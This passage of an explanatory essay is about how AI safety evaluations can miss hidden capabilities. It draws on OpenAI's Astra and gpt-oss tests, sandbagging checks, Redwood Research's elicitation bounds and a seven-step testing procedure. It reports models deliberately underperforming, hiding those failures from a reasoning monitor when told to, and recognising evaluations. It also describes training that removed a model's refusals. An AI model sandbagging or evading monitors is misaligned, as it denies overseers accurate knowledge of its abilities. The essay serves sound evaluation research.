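OpenAI used various elicitation methods on Astra, including different prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The company describes the results as a lower bound and says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and other scaffolding might bring out more. It does not quantify this uncertainty, for example by stating how many points below a threshold a score must be before it treats the model as safely below that threshold.

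METR's experiment with GPT-4 and the estimate cited by the UK AI Security Institute are of limited help in choosing such a margin because both concern earlier models. A newer model may need less help with its tools, or may gain more from good tools because it can use them for longer.

Generous scoring can also serve as elicitation. In ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Memory may explain part of this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its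 predecessor, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws.

Outside testers have little time to search for hidden abilities. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It received the updated variants only a week before the final report. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time to test the earlier GPT-6 Astra and could not complete its agent tests. A few weeks may be enough to find out whether a model refuses, but that is a short time to find an unusual prompt like the one that restored GPT-4o's chess skill, especially if nobody already suspects that the ability is there.

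### Training an open model for the worst case

Once a company has released a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and the company can't undo the release. Before OpenAI released the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested the result (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

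The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general science score held up. They then trained it further in each field. For biology, they trained it on relevant questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking exercises and kept back the hardest set for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

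They compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the High level, and with three open models from other developers. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, because the ordinary version refused only 0.7% of the time there.

#### Biology

On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored higher than the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown what an attacker could get from it.

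Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. On four other tests that SecureBio helped run, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

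#### Cybersecurity

Training made little difference here. The score on the hardest exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

The two changes that had helped in biology did not help with the cybersecurity tasks, because the original model never refused them and the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases. Most of its failures came from poor agent skills, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Developers already train hard against such faults, and Wallace and colleagues say this is why extra training on hacking exercises achieved so little.

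The researchers also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger model, a precursor to o3. They tried it again after gpt-oss had reworded the solutions in its own style, which should have made them easier to imitate. Neither attempt helped. Since one good demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, this is fairly good evidence that gpt-oss had no easily recovered skill at these exercises. It is weaker evidence about kinds of hacking that the demonstrations did not cover.

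#### What the comparison can support

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training.

The second conclusion was that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do with other open models. Those models did not receive the same training, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss. This strengthens the conclusion, because equal training would probably have narrowed any lead gpt-oss had. But it also means the other models' scores understate what an attacker could get those models to do. Wallace and colleagues make this point, and they warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if each adds only a little to the last.

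Their estimate of the worst case may also be too low, because the training sets were small, the scaffolding was simple, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. But they found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology-related data. An attacker might therefore gain little from a modest amount of extra pretraining.

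The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity a year later. The method is still the most thorough elicitation in these documents, because it combines training, tools and many attempts.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

Developers also look for sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of a check on its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from four versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. Another Claude model graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, low helpfulness, or any sign that the model had considered these.

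A check like this works best when the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI tested how far it could rely on that by telling GPT-6 Astra to underperform. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring program then checked its written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

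Astra hid its deliberate failures only when instructed to. When the prompt merely mentioned that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor caught about as many cases as it did without the warning. The experiment shows that the model can hide deliberate failures, but gives no evidence that it has done so in a real evaluation.

Some models can also do more than others without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately. The institute estimated that Astra could solve about half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

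It is also becoming harder to test models without their noticing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic indicated in Help Net Security that their behaviour in tests is a less certain guide to their behaviour in use. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

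None of these checks is designed to find an ability that post-training has suppressed by accident. A grader looking for low helpfulness might notice unusually short or lazy answers but would have no reason to flag a confident wrong answer.

### Abilities that helpful-only models may also have lost

The helpful-only, classifier-free and specially fine-tuned models in these evaluations had all been through post-training, so they may have lost variety, calibration and in-context steerability, as the chat models did. The worst-case training of gpt-oss would probably not have restored these, because it rewarded correct answers and successful attacks.

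These losses could affect some safety tests. An influence campaign, for example, may depend on writing convincingly as many different people. If post-training has made a model's characters sound alike, a helpful-only version will probably have the same weakness, and its score will understate what someone could achieve by restoring the lost variety. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 don't show whether this happened.

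OpenAI's test with the evolving bacterial virus is a more direct case, because its score depends on calibration. The model scores every possible mutation, which determines each mutation's probability, and OpenAI measures the average negative log-likelihood of the mutations that later appeared. The Gemma and Qwen chat models did much worse than their base models on this kind of loss, even where accuracy was similar. The better of Astra's two results was 12.58, and the threshold was 9.40. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, Astra would have to give the observed mutations about 24 times as much probability on average (exp(3.18)) to reach the threshold.

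Overconfidence could account for some of that shortfall, though perhaps not much. Astra had access to Python and to specialised biology models, so its forecasts may come from a program it wrote rather than from its own token probabilities. OpenAI could check by rescaling the forecasts on separate data and measuring how much the loss falls. Overconfidence doesn't affect another of OpenAI's Critical tests, which scores only how the model ranks the candidates. Astra scored 0.528 on that test, below the threshold of 0.600 and nearly identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

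### Why developers may see little need to test base models

Developers can answer much of this concern by pointing out that most safety thresholds cover coding, long tasks and scientific work, which post-training is meant to improve. The GPT-4 base model, for example, did far worse than the chat version on METR's agent tasks. In some areas, a hidden ability could no longer change a model's classification, because OpenAI already places GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

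Companies also don't rely on capability scores alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including restricted computing environments and monitoring, so that one failure need not lead to harm. These layers help if they apply whatever the model scored, but they help less where a developer adds its strongest safeguards only after a model crosses a capability threshold, since a hidden ability would delay those safeguards.

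The reply is weakest for tasks where an attacker can try hundreds of times and easily recognise a success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the post-trained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the hardest hacking exercises. They considered this feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, though probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In the mathematics tests of Yue and colleagues, base models overtook their trained versions at tens or hundreds of attempts. The base checkpoint of gpt-oss might do the same on hacking exercises, or it might fail because it is a poor agent, as GPT-4's base model was. Running both checkpoints through the same exercises, with the same number of attempts, would show which happens.

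## How should an evaluation be designed when abilities may be hidden?

How hard an evaluator should search for hidden abilities depends on what the score is supposed to show. A hospital that wants to know how often a chat model recommends the wrong dose should test the product its doctors will use, and can ignore abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. But if a developer wants to claim that nobody can get serious help with a cyberattack from its model, it has to allow for people who will try much harder than an ordinary user, and perhaps for people who can retrain the model.

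### Matching the elicitation to the claim

| Access | Claim | Elicitation the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only, ordinary use | The product scores X in normal use | The default test on the shipped version, with its usual tools and safeguards |
| Prompts only, determined user | No user is likely to get more than X | Prompt search, worked examples, repeated attempts and the user's own tools |
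| Fine-tuning service | No customer is likely to get more than X | The same, plus light fine-tuning within the limits of the service |
| Open weights | Nobody with a stated budget is likely to get more than X | The same, plus full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and activation steering |

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, states its claim before measuring anything. The claim concerns a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, who can hold long conversations with a model through a commercial interface and add material to the prompt. A score after fine-tuning would be irrelevant because this person can only send prompts. *FUSE* also separates capability from actual harm, which depends on the user's intent, the setting and any output filter.

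The elicitation effort in an evaluation should match that of the people the claim is about. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their elicitation skill, computing power, and the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, commits the companies that sign it to elicitation at least as capable as that of the relevant misusers, and to tests that reflect the tools and scaffolding the model will have in use.

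*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one policy under which elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those of the actors in each threat model. Such a commitment is hard to check unless the developer says what resources it has assumed. The review scores the policy at 75% on this point and asks for more detail on those resources and on how much compute the developer uses for fine-tuning.

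A claim about a model with private weights may still have to cover more than prompting. In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) points out that someone could steal the weights or an employee could modify the model. A claim that covers theft needs the open-weights tests even if the developer never releases the model.

### When does elicitation set an upper limit?

A safety claim needs an upper bound on a model's ability, but an evaluation score provides only a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* analyses when elicitation can provide an upper bound. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to find a number that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a test task that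 resembles the real one, elicit the best performance they can, and extrapolate from the result to the measure of risk.

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates what people who might misuse a model could get it to do. A team of testers stands in for those people, and the estimate holds if the testers are at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and both groups can read about better techniques when they are published. The developer can then repeat the evaluation and respond if the model has become more dangerous.

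This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to match everything the research community might invent later, which Redwood Research considers probably impossible. A claim about an open-weight model's abilities therefore needs a forecast of future methods as well as a test.

*Generalisation-bounding elicitation* covers abilities that appear in use because some input unlocks them, whether or not anyone intended it. In a harmless example, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo made far fewer illegal chess moves with some prompts than with others. Comparing the testers' skills with the users' doesn't help here, because the uncertainty is about the model. For this case, Redwood Research examines prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning for a specific capability.

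#### Prompting a helpful-only model

The argument for this method is that an evaluator can list the ways a model might underperform, that helpful-only training removes most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. Redwood Research's list includes sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, and imitating humans on tasks where another approach would work better. Helpful-only training should remove a behaviour that appears during the training. Reluctance to do harm probably will appear if the developer includes some dangerous tasks, but sandbagging might not, because a model could sandbag only on the few tests that matter most.

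The argument is weaker for abilities that post-training has hidden by accident. For example, a model's answers may become less varied throughout helpful-only training, but the training will not correct this unless repetitive answers earn a lower reward.

In a post, Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses looks normal. Redwood judged models of the time barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. GPT-6 Astra has since hidden deliberate failures from a monitor when OpenAI told it to.

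Such evidence is less useful against accidental suppression, because a model can lose an ability without any strategy. If a developer post-trains every model in a series the same way, their scores could all be too low and still follow a smooth trend.

#### Fine-tuning for a specific capability

The alternative is to train the model on tasks like those in the test. This works only if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, and if the training penalises the underperformance enough to remove it.

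If the training set is small, it may contain no tasks that use the hidden ability. In Redwood Research's example, a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms only on a task about collusion, and that task falls in the test half, the training does not penalise it. A larger training set reduces this risk. If 2% of all tasks use the hidden ability, a random training set of 50 tasks will include none of them 36% of the time, and a set of 150 will include none 5% of the time.

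Making the training tasks more like the test tasks also helps reveal hidden abilities, but the model may then learn the skill from the training. Using training tasks that differ from the test avoids this but may not fix the underperformance on the test. No choice of tasks removes both problems, so the evaluator needs a control model to measure how much the training teaches.

Training can also fail because the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do by itself. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so a model that copied the experts might do worse.

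Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a developer has a stronger safety case if a dangerous ability does not appear even after reinforcement learning, but a model that recognises the purpose of the training could avoid showing the ability. Redwood Research suggests having people propose strategies to the model and check that it follows them. This could also help with a model that has merely lost the habit of trying a good approach.

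### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below start with most of the tests that require fewer resources, which partly answers the objection that thorough elicitation requires too many. If a model already exceeds a threshold on the default test, and memorised answers do not explain the score, the evaluator can stop there.

#### 1. Fix the claim and the budget

Before seeing any results, the evaluator writes down the claim being tested, the threshold and the budget. The budget covers staff time, training examples, compute, tokens per attempt and attempts per problem. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on an AI agent's compute changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap used.

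The evaluator also divides the questions into three sets, for training, development and final scoring, and keeps near-duplicates in the same set. This answers the objection that elicitation amounts to training on the test, as long as nobody uses the final set for anything else, but fine-tuning could still teach the model the skill.

#### 2. Run the default test and read the failures

METR recommends sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them:

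- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. Examples are refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its work without checking it. The evaluator corrects these even in the final test.
- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development set but accepts any that remain in the final test.
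- Trade-offs have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on another. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for instance. The evaluator may correct these in the final test or fix them only on the development set.

METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment. They may lead an evaluator to mistake some effects of post-training for real limits. For example, METR lists poor calibration and difficulty using earlier information in the context as real failures, but post-training can weaken calibration and in-context steerability. Testing the base checkpoint can help show whether the weakness predates post-training.

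The opposite mistake is to overestimate a model, which METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns may happen if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. Reporting the score with and without corrections for spurious failures would show how much it depends on these judgments.

#### 3. Search for prompts on the development set

The search for the best prompt should include the formats in which the task would have appeared during pretraining, as well as worked examples, prefilled openings, explicit instructions and repeated attempts. Evaluators should then score the best prompt on questions that weren't used in the search, because its lead may be partly luck.

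Under METR's stopping rule, the evaluator first addresses every spurious failure. They can then stop once they have addressed either all the major types of failure, or the top five if new types are emerging. A development score much higher than the final score may mean that the evaluator fitted the prompt too closely to the development set, especially if the failures also look different.

#### 4. Test the base checkpoint with examples

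Evaluators should give the base checkpoint worked examples and test it on the same questions as the chat model, with the same number of attempts and sampling settings. If the base checkpoint scores higher, they have a reason to keep looking for a better chat prompt. A lower score is only weak evidence that post-training hasn't hidden an ability, because a base model may fail for lack of practice with the task.

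Outside evaluators often can't run this test because they have neither the weights nor the base checkpoint. Under the EU code, companies should give evaluators, including outside ones, the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. This could include a base checkpoint, which has usually had no safety training, but the example in the code is a helpful-only model. If the developer won't share the base checkpoint, the evaluator can ask the developer to run the evaluator's questions and scoring program on it. If that isn't possible either, the evaluator should report that the test is missing.

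Time is another limit. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

#### 5. Fine-tune lightly alongside a control

The control is a model that the evaluator believes lacks the ability. The evaluator trains it and the model being tested with the same examples, number of steps and learning rate. The control helps the evaluator judge whether a gain is unusually large, since even harmless models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game sometimes improved after training.

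No commercial model has a perfect control, so a good substitute would be a model of similar size and general skill whose developer filtered the subject out of its pretraining data.

The evaluator can first train both models on an unrelated subject with the same answer format, score them, and then train them on the subject of the test. Like train-before-test, this reduces the effect of unequal practice with the format. The evaluator could also use excess description length to estimate how much each model learned. Results from light fine-tuning can vary greatly between runs, so the evaluator should repeat each run with different random seeds.

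This is the most demanding step. It adds little if the claim is only about ordinary use, but it is necessary if the claim is about people who can train the model. METR gives outside evaluators another reason to elicit abilities actively, since a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation.

#### 6. Score every condition on the held-out questions

The evaluator should test every model and prompt on the same final questions. They can then compare two conditions question by question, which usually gives a more precise result than comparing two separate averages.

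METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable, and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. A procedure that recovers abilities from a locked model may still fail when the suppression is accidental, and Redwood Research points out that this check works only for abilities that someone has already observed.

#### 7. Report every condition with its cost and uncertainty

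For each condition, the evaluator reports the score, its margin of error, and the effort and resources it took. The evaluator also reports searches that found nothing, as AISI's researchers do, partly to save colleagues from repeating them. METR asks evaluators to explain the failures in the final test and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement.

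### An invented case with a 50% threshold

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if people can get its chat model to answer at least 50% of the questions on a test of a dangerous skill. The final set has 400 questions.

| Condition | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Default test | 31% | ±4.5 points |
| Best prompt | 38% | ±4.8 points |
| Base checkpoint with examples | 44% | ±4.9 points |
| Light fine-tuning | 57% | ±4.9 points |
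| Control before training | 12% | ±3.2 points |
| Control after the same training | 20% | ±3.9 points |

The estimated elicitation gap is 7 points when the budget allows only prompting and 26 points when it also allows light fine-tuning. The margins of error account only for the limited number of questions, not for differences between training runs.

#### Did the training recover a hidden ability?

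The control gained 8 points from the same training. If new learning also accounts for 8 points of the chat model's 26-point gain, the other 18 came from ability it already had, which was enough to score about 49%.

Comparing odds gives a lower estimate. Training multiplied the control's odds of a correct answer by 1.83, and dividing the chat model's final odds by the same factor corresponds to an accuracy of about 42%. The evaluator can't tell from the data which calculation is better, and a more capable model may learn more than the control from the same examples. The training probably recovered some hidden ability, but the evaluator can't say whether the model already had enough to pass 50%.

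The base checkpoint scored 44%, which suggests that post-training may have hidden part of the ability. That is 13 points higher than the score on the default test, but the comparison is unfair because the base checkpoint also had worked examples. It is only 6 points higher than the score with the best chat prompt, and judging by the averages alone, that difference could be due to chance. Comparing the answers question by question might show whether it is.

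#### What follows for each kind of access

For ordinary use, 31% is the relevant score. People sometimes object that elicitation produces scores no real user would reach, and they are right to disregard the 57% when the claim is about ordinary use.

For a determined user who can only write prompts, the evaluator can report that the best prompt found scored 38%, with a margin of error reaching about 43%. This does not show that every other prompt would stay below 50%. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* considers strict guarantees of that kind unachievable, and proposes instead predicting a range of capability and treating the model differently if the 95% upper bound crosses the threshold.

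That range has to allow for better prompts that the search missed. If the search found half of the gain available from prompting, the best possible prompt would score 45%, and if it found only a third, the best prompt would score 52%, which is over the threshold. Tests on password-locked models give some idea of how much of the gain a search misses, but the share varies widely between locks. While the weights stay private, the developer can treat the 38% as provisional and repeat the search as prompting methods improve.

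If the developer offers a fine-tuning service, a customer with the same budget can reach about 57%, or about 52% at the low end of the margin of error. The developer should therefore add the safeguards, whether the training recovered the ability or taught it. If the control had risen from 12% to 45%, there would be no sign of a hidden ability, but customers could still get a model that scores 57%. The developer could reasonably object if its service would reject the training data, and the evaluator would then need to test whether a customer could get around that screening.

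If the weights are open, the developer can conclude from the 57% reached with light fine-tuning that the model is over the 50% threshold, but not by how much. An attacker can train for longer, use better data and keep the best of several runs. For the same reason, if light fine-tuning had reached only 45%, the developer could not have claimed that the model was below 50% for everyone who might download it. To support that claim, the developer would have to train the model much more heavily, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, and forecast what later methods might add.
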